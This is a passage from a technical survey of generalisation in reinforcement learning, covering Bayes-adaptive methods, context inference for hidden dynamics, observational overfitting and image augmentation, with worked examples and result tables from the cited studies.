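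If the box moves, the probability that it is light rises to $0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15) \approx 0.73$, and lifting now earns about 0.18 on average. If the box stays put, the probability falls to $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.35) \approx 0.22$, and the robot should leave it. The box moves 55% of the time, so pushing first earns $0.55 \times 0.18 - 0.05$, or about 0.05 on average. That is better than leaving the box untouched, but only because the result of the push can change whether the robot lifts the box.

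A Bayes-adaptive MDP applies this reasoning to whole episodes by including the belief in the state. The agent's state is now the pair $(s, b)$, and the best achievable value satisfies

$$V(s, b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta) \Big[ R(s, a, \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)\, V(s', b') \Big],$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the agent observes $s'$. (This version assumes that the rewards carry no further evidence.) The dynamics of the enlarged problem are fully known, since the agent can calculate how likely each outcome is under its current belief and how that outcome would change the belief. Solving it gives the Bayes-optimal policy, which gathers information exactly when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. That policy also has the highest average return under $p$ of any policy that does not see $\theta$. So if domain randomisation trained an adaptive policy perfectly,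 the result would be Bayes-optimal for the training distribution.

Exact solutions can be computed only for small problems. With four actions and ten possible next states, there are 40 combinations of action and outcome at each step, and about $10^{16}$ possible histories after ten steps. Some histories lead to the same belief, which reduces the computation in simple cases. If the warehouse robot could push repeatedly, it would need to remember only how many pushes had moved the box and how many had not. But a walking robot's belief is a distribution over many continuous quantities, usually with no simple formula for updating it, and the agent would need the best action for every combination of state and distribution.

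### Approximating the belief with neural networks

The simplest approximation is a recurrent policy, a network that carries a vector of memory from one step to the next:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, h_t).$$

The network takes the latest observation, the previous action and sometimes the previous reward, and outputs an action. Developers train it with the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss on randomised environments. No part of the network has to represent a probability, but if remembering how far the foot slid leads to higher returns, training will tend to put that information into $h_t$. However, the return is the only signal about what to remember, and it may arrive long after the relevant evidence.

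Zintgraf, Shiarlis, Igl and colleagues (2019) gave the memory a training signal of its own in *VariBAD*. An encoder network reads the states, actions and rewards so far, written $\tau_{:t}$, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian belief $q(m \mid \tau_{:t})$ over a vector $m$ that stands for the unknown MDP. The policy receives the current state along with this mean and variance, so it can act differently when the encoder is uncertain. For an episode that ends at step $H$, the encoder trains to maximise

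$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H} \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

The expectation measures how well a second network, the decoder, predicts the states and rewards of the whole episode from $m$, including steps that the encoder has not yet received. The KL term measures how far the new belief is from the previous one, which discourages changes that the evidence does not justify. The policy learns to maximise return, as usual. The decoder is needed only in training, because at deployment the agent just updates its belief and acts.

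Teacher–student training uses the physical parameters that are available in a simulator. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) applied it to a four-legged robot in *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation). In the first stage, an encoder compresses the true simulation parameters, such as payload, motor strength and friction, into a short code $z$. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder together with a policy that takes the robot's state, its previous action and $z$ as input. In the second stage, a student network receives only the last half second or so of states and actions and learns to output an estimate $\hat{z}$ that minimises the squared error $\|\hat{z} - z\|^2$. The robot then walks using the trained policy and the student's estimates, with no further training in the real world.

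The student can learn faster than a purely recurrent policy because it gets a correct answer at every step. Since $z$ was trained through the policy's return, the student need not recover physical details that the policy never uses. But the method falls short of Bayes-optimal behaviour in two ways. First, the squared-error loss leads the student to output an average when the evidence is ambiguous. If a history fits two loads equally well and their codes are $-1$ and $+1$, the best estimate under this loss is 0, which may be the code of a third load. Second, the policy learned with access to the true parameters, so training did not encourage actions like the warehouse robot's push.

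### When memory improves on randomisation alone

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on a real robot arm that had to push a puck across a table to a target position. They trained the policies entirely in simulation and randomised 95 parameters, including the masses of the arm's links, the damping of its joints, the puck's mass and friction, and the time between actions. The critic, a network that estimates returns and is used only in training, received the true parameters, but the policy did not.

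The recurrent policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm. A memoryless policy trained on the same randomised simulations succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and one that also received a short history of states and actions succeeded in 70% of 20. A memoryless policy trained without randomisation failed all ten trials. Randomisation clearly helped, but it is less certain that memory did. With only 12 trials, the memoryless policy's success rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and the recurrent policy's lead is about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. The recurrent policy also did better in simulation, with a success rate of 91% compared with 83% for the memoryless one.

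In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) gave a theory of when randomisation needs memory. They model the simulator as a set of MDPs and ask how much return the policy from domain randomisation loses compared with the best policy for the real environment. A simplified version of their argument shows why memory matters. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely simulated environments, one of which matches reality, and let $\Delta_i(\pi)$ be the return that $\pi$ loses in environment $i$ compared with a policy designed for it. Suppose also that some learning algorithm, starting from scratch in any of these environments, would lose at most $L(H)$ over an episode of $H$ steps.

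That learning algorithm is itself an adaptive policy, because it chooses actions from the history of the episode. The best adaptive policy under domain randomisation must do at least as well on average, so its average loss is at most $L(H)$. No single $\Delta_i$ can be negative, so the loss in any one environment, including the real one, is at most

$$\Delta_i(\pi) \le M \cdot L(H).$$

If $L(H)$ grows more slowly than $H$, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, without any training in the real world. A memoryless policy can't imitate a learning algorithm, and Chen and colleagues show that its loss can grow in proportion to $H$. In the earlier example of the floor with unknown grip, the best memoryless policy loses 40 points over 100 steps, while the adaptive policy loses 0.6.

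The argument assumes that training finds the best adaptive policy and that the real environment is among the simulated ones. It also assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes, because otherwise no learning algorithm can keep its losses small. For example, a robot that damages a leg while testing the floor may lose return for the rest of the episode. The guarantee does not apply when such damage is possible, although memory still helps if the robot has a safe way to gather evidence.

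Jeen and colleagues tested memory in a different setting, where the agent must also handle tasks it has never trained on. It first learns from recorded behaviour without rewards. It then receives a sample of states labelled with their rewards for a new task, and must produce a policy for that task without further learning. The method they extend trains two networks, $F$ and $B$, so that their product predicts how much time the agent will spend in each future state. Averaging $B(s)$ over the labelled states, weighted by reward, gives a vector $z$ that represents the task, and the policy picks the action with the highest $F(s, a, z)^\top z$.

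In this method, if $F$ receives an incomplete state, it mispredicts where actions lead, and if $B$ receives one, the agent may infer the wrong task. Jeen and colleagues therefore gave $F$, $B$ and the policy separate recurrent networks, each trained on sequences of 32 observations and actions.

When the simulated bodies had twice the usual mass and damping, outside the training range, memory raised the overall score from 369 to 586 for a running two-legged body called Cheetah, from 333 to 704 for a four-legged one, and from 316 to 478 for a two-legged walker. At the usual values, in the middle of that range, memory raised the four-legged body's score from 551 to 767 but left the other two scores about the same, apparently because a single way of moving suited Cheetah and the walker well enough there.

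An agent given its last four observations and actions directly, without a recurrent network, scored below the memoryless agent in five of the six comparisons. In another test, on a walker whose observations sometimes dropped out, replacing the recurrent network with a transformer or a structured state-space model lowered the scores, and training collapsed when both $F$ and $B$ used one of these alternatives. Adding memory also increased the time for a run on one graphics processor from six hours to about 20 hours.

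Each method was trained five times and scored at the point in training where test performance peaked, so the absolute scores are somewhat inflated. In two of the tests at twice the usual values, the agent with memory even beat a reference agent trained directly on the test dynamics. Jeen and colleagues suggest that the reference agent had less varied data because the data-collection program had difficulty moving the heavier bodies.

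### How much the memory has to keep

*Observations Meet Actions* offers formal definitions of what an encoder should retain. Let $C$ be the hidden context, $O$ the recent stretch of the episode that the encoder reads, and $Z$ the code it outputs. The mutual information $I(C; O)$ measures how much $O$ reduces uncertainty about $C$. An encoder is "observation sufficient" if

$$I(C; Z) = I(C; O),$$

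which means that the code retains everything in $O$ that helps to identify the context. It is "weakly control sufficient" if some policy that sees only the state and $Z$ achieves the same average return as the best policy that sees $C$. The strong version requires the optimal value of every action given the code to equal its value given the true context:

$$Q_Z^*(s, a, z) = Q^*(s, a, c)$$

for every context $c$ that could have produced the code $z$. Here, $Q^*$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

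Even when an encoder keeps all the available evidence, the policy may earn less than one that sees the hidden context. The paper's example has two equally likely contexts and two actions. Each action is right in one context, where it earns 1, and wrong in the other, where it earns $-1$. The agent gets one observation, which indicates the correct context with probability $p$. An encoder that outputs the exact belief about the context discards no evidence, but the best policy still earns only $|2p - 1|$ on average. With $p = 0.8$, that is 0.6, compared with 1 for a policy that sees the context. A better encoder would not help, because the observation does not contain the missing evidence.

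The paper also claims that strong control sufficiency always implies observation sufficiency, but its proof assumes that contexts with different dynamics also differ in the value of some action. Without this assumption, the claim can fail. Suppose the context determines only which of two equally rewarding rooms lies behind a door. An encoder that ignores the context can give the correct value of every action, so it is strongly control sufficient. But it discards what the room reveals about the context, so it is not observation sufficient.

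In practice, the paper's method, Bottlenecked Contextual Policy Optimization (BCPO), trains an encoder on the last ten states, actions and rewards. The encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes and minimises

$$\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid o) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) - \hat{I}(C; Z).$$

The KL term penalises codes that carry a lot of information, while the estimate $\hat{I}(C; Z)$ rewards codes that are similar within a context and different between contexts. Calculating this estimate requires information about which training episodes shared a context, which the policy does not receive. The weight $\beta$ starts small so that early codes are detailed, then increases during training to remove redundant information. The policy takes the state and the code as inputs and is trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that also rewards some randomness in the agent's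 actions.

The experiments hide physical parameters in six simulated control tasks. In five of them, a single factor scales the mass of part of the body, ranging from 0.75 to 2 in training and from 0.5 to 2.5 in testing. In CartPole, the factor scales the pole's mass and length and the cart's mass. The table gives average test returns after 500,000 training steps for BCPO and four of its competitors. System identification here means making a single best guess of the parameters while training a policy on that guess. PEARL is an earlier method that also infers a code from recent transitions.

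| Method | CartPole | Hopper | Walker | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, no history | 384 | 1,266 | 1,716 | 2,450 | 1,685 | 2,018 |
| Last ten steps as extra input | 419 | 1,477 | 1,742 | 2,178 | 102 | 698 |
| System identification | 10 | 31 | 32 | −150 | −4 | 101 |
| PEARL | 296 | 1,104 | 1,559 | 976 | 1,741 | 1,876 |
| BCPO | 365 | 1,234 | 1,652 | 3,129 | 1,965 | 2,106 |

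These scores put BCPO first on only three of the six tasks (Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid), although *Observations Meet Actions* describes it as dominating five. Memoryless domain randomisation beat it on the other three. Another memoryless policy, trained on four fixed masses in rotation, came within 300 points of BCPO on Cheetah and within 30 on Humanoid. So although the masses varied nearly threefold in training, a policy that ignored history often did about as well as one that inferred a code. Hiding a parameter does not by itself create much need for memory, as was also the case for Jeen and colleagues' walker at its usual mass.

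Feeding in the raw history worked best on CartPole and Hopper, whose states are small, and failed on Ant and Humanoid. Humanoid's state has 348 numbers, so ten steps of history add more than 3,000 inputs, most of them irrelevant to the mass. An encoder helps by compressing the history before it reaches the policy. All the agents had the same limited training, so a method that learns slowly would score poorly in this table even if it eventually caught up.

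The collapse of system identification seems at odds with RMA's success on a real robot, since both methods rely on a single estimate of the context. *Observations Meet Actions* attributes the collapse to this reliance. When the estimate is wrong, the policy acts on a false context and drifts into states that the predictor has not seen, which makes the next estimate worse. RMA avoids some of this by first training its policy on correct codes, then training the student on the states that the student's own estimates lead to. The system identification baseline's near-zero scores, even on CartPole, may therefore reflect how it was trained more than a general weakness of estimating parameters.

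The paper also tested BCPO with masses from 0.1 to 5 times the usual values. Returns fell smoothly beyond the training range. This may be because the encoder still infers unseen contexts, as the paper argues, but a policy that ignored the encoder's code could also get gradually worse as the body became harder to control.

### Giving the policy the true context

Showing a policy the true context removes the need to infer it, but sometimes makes the policy perform worse. In theory this can never happen, because a policy that receives the pair $(s, c)$ can ignore $c$ and behave like one that receives only $s$. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) compares four ways of handling context: one group of agents never sees it, another receives its true value alongside the state at every step, and the other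 two infer it from past transitions. The context is the time between steps in CartPole, the length of the pendulum in Pendulum, the engine's power in MountainCar, and the mass of the torso in Ant.

The table shows the area under each learning curve, which sums the returns over training. Higher is better, and each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Task | Context hidden | True context given | Inferred, encoder trained to predict | Inferred, encoder trained with the policy |
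|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,018 | 285,528 |
| Pendulum | −115,649 | −80,745 | −108,771 | −78,892 |
| MountainCar | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 103,512 | 510,677 |
| Ant | 57,552 | −20,673 | 53,651 | 62,282 |

Knowing the true context was essential in MountainCar because some cars had negative power, which reverses the controls, so the same state required opposite actions in different contexts. Knowing the context made almost no difference in CartPole. In Ant, agents that received the true mass of the torso did far worse than agents that received no context.

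Ndir and colleagues treated the true context as an upper bound on performance. Since the informed agents could have ignored the extra number, their poor result on Ant must come from the training process. The network may have reacted too strongly to an input on a different scale from the others, or it may have learned a separate behaviour for each training mass and so shared less experience between them. The area under the curve also penalises slow learning, so the gap may have been smaller at the end of training than in these totals. According to Ndir and colleagues, the earlier benchmark study *Contextualize Me* also found that direct access to the context does not always help. Both studies added the context to the observation as extra numbers, so the finding may apply only to this simple way of supplying it.

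Ndir and colleagues propose training the encoder and the policy together. In the usual two-stage approach, the encoder first learns to predict the next state, then stays fixed while the policy trains. Its code therefore describes the dynamics in general, including parts that the policy never encounters. Joint training instead passes the policy's training signal back through the encoder, so the code captures what matters for the policy's own behaviour. They argue that this suits zero-shot tests, because the policy will not change and does not need information about other ways of acting. RMA learns its code $z$ in the same way, except that its encoder takes the true parameters as input.

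The joint method beat the two-stage one on all four tasks, and on Pendulum and Ant it also beat a policy given the true context. But these are training results, and both methods that infer the context had an advantage in training that they lose at deployment. During training, the encoder reads stored transitions from any earlier episode with the same context, whereas at deployment it has only the current episode. Before the first action it has no transitions at all, so the code starts at zero.

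### Learning from few training contexts

All of these methods need training data from many contexts, which can be hard to get if each one requires building a new environment. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, start from a single context and use known physics to estimate what would have happened in others nearby. Suppose an agent in context $c_0$ takes an action and arrives in state $s'$. If the designer can calculate how the next state would change with the context, written $\partial_c T$, then the next state in a nearby context $c_0 + \Delta c$ is approximately

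$$\bar{s}' = s' + \partial_c T \, \Delta c.$$

A similar formula corrects the reward. Suppose a block slides at 2 metres per second while a motor accelerates it at 3 metres per second squared and friction slows it. With a friction coefficient of 0.3 and gravity of 9.8, its speed after a tenth of a second is $2 + 0.1 \times (3 - 0.3 \times 9.8) = 2.006$. Raising the coefficient by 1 would lower this speed by 0.98, so raising it by 0.1 lowers it by 0.098, to 1.908. The agent can add this artificial transition to its training data without simulating the rougher floor. The correction is exact here because speed depends linearly on the coefficient. In general, it is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the change in the parameter grows.

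Chapman and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the resulting error in the estimated value of an action grows with the square of the distance from the training context. In a grid world where the agent sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell, doubling the distance roughly quadrupled the error, as the theorem predicts. The theorem requires a discount factor small enough to offset how strongly the dynamics and the policy amplify small differences. Many robots would not meet this condition at the usual discount factor of about 0.99, so the experiments are better evidence for realistic tasks.

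In those experiments, training with the artificial data usually did about as well as local domain randomisation, which simulates the nearby contexts for real, and better than training on one context alone. It sometimes beat randomisation on a pendulum task with varying gravity and target torque. It did somewhat worse than randomisation for some directions in a task where a four-legged body had to run in a specified direction. In a similar task with a target speed, training on one context alone did best at the highest speeds, which suggests caution about relying on the corrections far from the training context.

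Like domain randomisation, the method makes the training data more varied, but it does not by itself address hidden parameters. The agents in this study saw the context, and Chapman and colleagues leave partly observable environments to future work.

*Robust Successor Features* also relies on some knowledge of the context, but it aims to handle new dynamics and new rewards together. It builds on successor features, a method for reusing experience when only the reward changes. This method describes each transition by a list of features, such as whether the agent reached an object, and assumes that the reward is a sum of these features weighted by $\mathbf{w}$. The agent learns how much of each feature it will collect in future. When the reward changes, it can immediately evaluate its actions by applying the new weights.

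The extension treats the dynamics in the same way. It assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of another set of features, with weights $\mathbf{p}$ that describe the environment, such as its friction or wind. The value of an action then takes the form

$$Q = \mathbf{p}^\top \tau(s, a, \mathbf{z}, \mathbf{q})\, \mathbf{w},$$

where $\tau$ is a learned table of predictions for a policy that suits reward weights $\mathbf{z}$ and dynamics $\mathbf{q}$. In a new environment, the agent inserts the new $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, compares the predictions for all the policies it knows, and takes the action with the highest value. If $\mathbf{p}$ differs from $\mathbf{q}$, the formula applies the new dynamics only to the first step and the old dynamics to the rest. The paper's bound on the lost return therefore includes a term that increases with the distance between the two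 and disappears when they match.

On a small grid-based benchmark, the method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6% on unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, compared with 86.7% for a version of successor features designed for changes in reward. The method reached 91.3% when trained on varied dynamics with a fixed reward, and 86.8% when trained on varied rewards with fixed dynamics. Varying the dynamics therefore accounted for most of the improvement on this benchmark.

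The assumption about dynamics may be hard to satisfy on a real robot. Mixing the transition probabilities of a dry floor and an icy one gives a floor on which the robot sometimes slips a long way and sometimes not at all. A floor of intermediate friction would instead make it slip a little on every step, and representing that requires more features. The agent also needs $\mathbf{p}$ to use the formula, and if friction is hidden, it must estimate $\mathbf{p}$ from its own movements.

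## Learning features that carry over to unseen observations

When the screen shows everything an agent needs, memory helps little. The agent has to learn which visual features to base its actions on, and when it trains on a limited set of levels, it can often earn full reward by relying on features that don't carry over to new levels.

### Observational overfitting

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "observational overfitting" for when an agent fits properties of its observations that are unrelated to the underlying dynamics. They trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving forward, and tested them on 11 others. The pixels that most influenced the agents included the timer, scoreboard, clouds and textures, because these all change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the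 scoreboard could reach the training target of 5,000 points.

Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The gain was modest, perhaps because the clouds and textures could still mislead the agent.

To study the effect in isolation, they fix a single MDP and let the level change only the observation function:

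$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

The function $f$ extracts what is the same in every level, such as the positions of the character and the enemies. The function $g_\theta$ produces the decoration of level $\theta$, and $h$ combines the two into the picture. The decoration also depends on the state $s$ (for example, clouds scroll past), so within one level an agent can choose good actions from the decoration alone.

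For example, suppose the right action is a number $s$, and the agent observes two numbers. The first is always $s$, while the second is $s$ in some levels and $-s$ in others. The agent outputs a weighted sum of the two. If it trains on one level where both numbers equal $s$, any weights that add up to 1 give the right action. Gradient descent from zero settles on 0.5 and 0.5, because the inputs are equal and so both weights receive the same updates. In a level where the second number is $-s$, this agent outputs $0.5s - 0.5s = 0$, whatever the right action is. If it had trained on one level of each type, only the weights 1 and 0 would have given the right action in both.

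Song and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-step control problem in which the action is a linear function of the observation. Gradient descent cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on the decorative inputs, so a generalisation gap remains. In experiments on longer linear problems, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative inputs.

Song and colleagues also tested how well three image networks could memorise levels by showing them only the decoration, which left nothing general to learn. On a linear control task, the smallest network, with 600,000 parameters, memorised 30 levels but not 50. A network with 622,000 parameters memorised two levels but not five, and one with 823,000 could not memorise two. On CoinRun, the largest network generalises best and the smallest worst. They attribute this to implicit regularisation, in which the architecture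 steers training towards simpler solutions without an explicit penalty. The larger networks also had more of the shortcut connections known as residual layers, so size alone may not explain the result.

This problem is hard to detect from training scores. Song and colleagues trained 16 architectures on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen earned the full 10 points in training, but their test scores ranged from 3 to 6.5.

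### More varied observations

More training levels help because a coincidence that holds in one level is likely to fail in another, as in the two-number example. But Cobbe and colleagues found that an agent may need thousands of levels, and a designer often doesn't have that many. The designer can instead vary the appearance of the available levels.

In visual randomisation, the designer changes a simulator's appearance but not its physics. Bertoin and Rachelson cite Tobin and colleagues, who used it in 2017 to prepare robots for images from real cameras. Lee and colleagues varied the images without access to the simulator, by passing each one through a layer with random weights that altered its colours and textures.

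Image augmentation edits the images the agent has already received. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) used eight edits: cropping, converting to greyscale, covering patches in black or in colour, flipping, rotating, filtering through a random layer and shifting the colours. An edit is safe only if it leaves the correct action and the value of the state unchanged. Flipping the image in a platform game, for example, changes the correct action from "jump right" to "jump left".

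Even a safe edit can disrupt PPO, which collects episodes with the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and then updates the policy several times on the same data. To correct for the changes it makes along the way, it weights each action by the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

which equals 1 before the first update. If the designer simply replaces the stored images with edited ones, the numerator becomes $\pi_\theta(a \mid f(s))$, where $f$ now stands for the edit. Suppose the network gives "jump" a probability of 0.5 on the original image and 0.1 on a recoloured copy. The ratio is then 0.2, as though the policy had already turned against jumping, although no update has taken place. Raileanu and colleagues show cases in which this kind of augmentation stopped PPO from learning a good policy.

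Their method, data-regularized actor-critic (DrAC), keeps the original images in the main objective and uses the edited ones only in two penalties:

$$G_\pi = \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(a \mid f(s,\nu))\big], \qquad G_V = \big(V_\phi(s) - V_\phi(f(s,\nu))\big)^2.$$

The random parameter $\nu$ sets the details of the edit, such as where to crop. The first penalty grows when the agent would act differently on the edited image, and the second grows when its value estimate changes. The agent then maximises

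$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\,(G_\pi + G_V),$$

with $\alpha_r$ setting the strength of the penalties. In the example, the first penalty pushes the probability of jumping in the recoloured image from 0.1 towards 0.5 without distorting the ratio.

The best edit varies from game to game, so Raileanu and colleagues also automated the choice. One version, UCB-DrAC, chooses among the eight edits by favouring those that have recently led to high returns, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The table gives average test returns over the 16 Procgen games, with plain PPO set to 100.

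| Choice of edit | Without the penalties | With the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Best edit for each game | 131.3 | 138.1 |
| Chosen during training (UCB) | 125.9 | 139.7 |
| Random edit each time | – | 103.4 |
| Cropping in every game | – | 132.7 |

Choosing a suitable edit mattered more than adding the penalties, and always cropping came close to the best result. Choosing an edit at random gained almost nothing, probably because some of the eight edits destroy information that the agent needs. Lee and colleagues' random recolouring scored 78.0 on the same scale, worse than no augmentation.

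Bertoin and Rachelson applied the augmentation inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, grids that record where it detected certain patterns. Their method, CLOP, goes through the cells of the deepest maps in random order and, with a fixed probability, swaps each with a neighbour. It makes the same swap in every map, so the features at one location stay together. CLOP is used only in training. An agent trained this way can still learn that an enemy is nearby, but it cannot rely on a feature being in one exact cell.

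CLOP narrowed the generalisation gap compared with plain PPO in 15 of the 16 Procgen games and raised test scores in 13. In BigFish, it raised the test score from 4.3 to 19.2. Training scores there also rose by about half, so some of that improvement came from learning the game better. In three games, Bertoin and Rachelson also tried covering patches of the input image, a seemingly similar method that often did worse than PPO.

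### Penalties on weights and information

A designer can also leave the data alone and limit what the network retains from them. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each update:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda_w)\,\theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_w$ the strength of the decay. This has a cost in the two-number example. The sum of squared weights is 0.5 for the misleading solution, 0.5 and 0.5, but 1 for the correct solution, 1 and 0, so weight decay favours the wrong one. Song and colleagues note that penalising only the weights that read the decoration would solve the problem in their setup, but a designer would have to know which inputs are decoration. Weight decay nevertheless helps on CoinRun, perhaps because memorising hundreds of levels takes larger weights than learning one rule for all of them.

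Dropout switches off random units, so the network cannot depend on a few of them always being active together. An information bottleneck instead discourages the network from retaining information about the input. The network converts each observation $s$ into a random code $z$ and chooses its action from $z$ alone. Training favours codes that predict good actions and penalises codes that reveal much about $s$. If a background detail does not help to choose the action, the code with the lowest penalty omits it.

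### The bottleneck and selective noise of IBAC-SNI

Igl and colleagues combined Information Bottleneck Actor Critic (IBAC), which applies an information bottleneck to an actor-critic agent, with Selective Noise Injection (SNI), which controls the noise the bottleneck adds. In an actor-critic agent, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates returns.

They compress features to address a problem early in training. A new agent sees little beyond the first few screens of each level, so many accidental patterns fit its experience, and its estimates of which actions are good are still unreliable. Penalising the agent for each detail it keeps makes it less likely to rely on these patterns.

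The bottleneck was originally a method for supervised learning. An agent has no labelled examples, so Igl and colleagues use the actions it took, weighted by their advantage $A(s,a)$, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L_{\text{IB}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-A(s,a)\,\log q_\theta(a \mid z) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z \mid s) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\Big].$$

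The encoder $p_\theta(z \mid s)$ maps each observation to a Gaussian distribution over codes, and $q_\theta(a \mid z)$ chooses the action. The first term raises the probability of actions that went well. The second measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard Gaussian that is the same for every observation.

If the encoder ignores the observation and always outputs the standard Gaussian, the second term is zero, but the agent cannot tell states apart. Suppose it uses one number in the code to report whether there is an enemy ahead, with mean 2 for "yes", mean $-2$ for "no" and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The KL term is then

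$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(2^2 + 0.5^2 - 1 - \ln 0.5^2\big) \approx 2.3.$$

The encoder will keep information about the enemy only if doing so improves the first term by more than $2.3\beta$. Igl and colleagues set $\beta$ to $10^{-4}$ on CoinRun, so even a fairly small improvement is enough.

The full loss adds two standard terms. One trains the critic, which also takes the compressed code as input. The other is an entropy bonus, which rewards some randomness in the agent's actions so that it keeps exploring.

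The noise in the code limits how much information gets through, but it also interferes with training. In supervised learning, noise in the model does not change the data. In reinforcement learning the policy collects its own data, as the gradient shows:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi^r}\left[\sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^r(a_t \mid s_t)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \big(r_t + \gamma V_\theta(s_{t+1}) - V_\theta(s_t)\big)\right].$$

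Here, $\pi^r$ is the policy that collected the episodes. Noise in $\pi^r$ can make the character fall into a pit, which ends the episode before the agent sees the rest of the level. Noise also affects the ratio, because the random draw during the update differs from the draw during play. If an action had probability 0.5 when the agent took it and has 0.25 under the new draw, its weight halves even though the network is the same. Noise in the critic $V_\theta$ distorts the bracket on the right, which the agent uses to judge whether the action was good. It also affects the critic's own training, which relies on the same estimates.

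SNI switches the noise off wherever it does not help to regularise. A bar marks a component without noise, so $\bar{\pi}_\theta$ uses the mean of the code instead of a random sample. For dropout, SNI draws one set of units to switch off and keeps it fixed while the agent collects a batch of data and learns from it. If $\mathcal{G}(\pi^r, \pi, V)$ is the gradient above, SNI uses the mixture

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{SNI}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{G}(\bar{\pi}^r, \bar{\pi}_\theta, \bar{V}_\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{G}(\bar{\pi}^r, \pi_\theta, \bar{V}_\theta).$$

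For both terms, the agent collects data and evaluates actions without noise. The first term updates the policy without noise too, which keeps the ratio stable. The second updates the noisy policy, so that the network still learns to work with an imprecise code. With $\lambda = 1$ the noise disappears, and the bottleneck reduces to a penalty on the squared size of the code. On CoinRun, an equal mixture worked better than $\lambda = 1$ for the bottleneck. Dropout learned fastest with $\lambda = 1$, apparently because at lower values its noise made the ratio much more variable.

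### The 2019 results and what replaced them

On Multiroom, the grid world with a new layout in every episode, IBAC-SNI solved an average of 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room ones over 30 runs. The other fully trained agents solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none with three rooms. The experiment had no separate test set, and the agents that failed on new layouts had not learned the training task either. The results therefore show that better features can make a varied task learnable, but not that they close a gap between training and test levels.

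The CoinRun experiment did separate the two. Agents trained on 500 levels and then played new levels of the highest difficulty. Every agent used weight decay and image augmentation, and most added one more technique. Adding dropout or batch normalisation lowered the test score, though the previous best agent had used batch normalisation. IBAC-SNI scored highest, but each result came from only three runs. The bottleneck's effect also depended on the other techniques. Without weight decay and augmentation, IBAC learned faster at first, but its test score fell as training continued.

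IBAC-SNI is no longer the leading method. In Raileanu and colleagues' comparison, where PPO scores 100, it averaged 102.9 and UCB-DrAC averaged 139.7. Its median score across games was only 86.2. Some of the test returns that Bertoin and Rachelson report show large differences that the average hides. IDAAC, from 2021, trains the actor and critic as separate networks and discourages features irrelevant to the task.

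| Game | PPO | IBAC-SNI | UCB-DrAC | IDAAC | CLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Maze | 5.1 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Heist | 2.7 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| BigFish | 4.3 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| StarPilot | 36.1 | 4.9 | 30.0 | 37.0 | 40.9 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 23.3 | 5.4 |

On CoinRun itself, IBAC-SNI now scores slightly below plain PPO, though these agents trained on 200 easy levels instead of the 500 that Igl and colleagues used. Its scores in Maze and Heist are far above the other methods'. The Maze figure needs checking, because the table lists an average of 10.0 with a spread of 0.7. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, which is the maximum, so there would be no spread if all the runs averaged 10.

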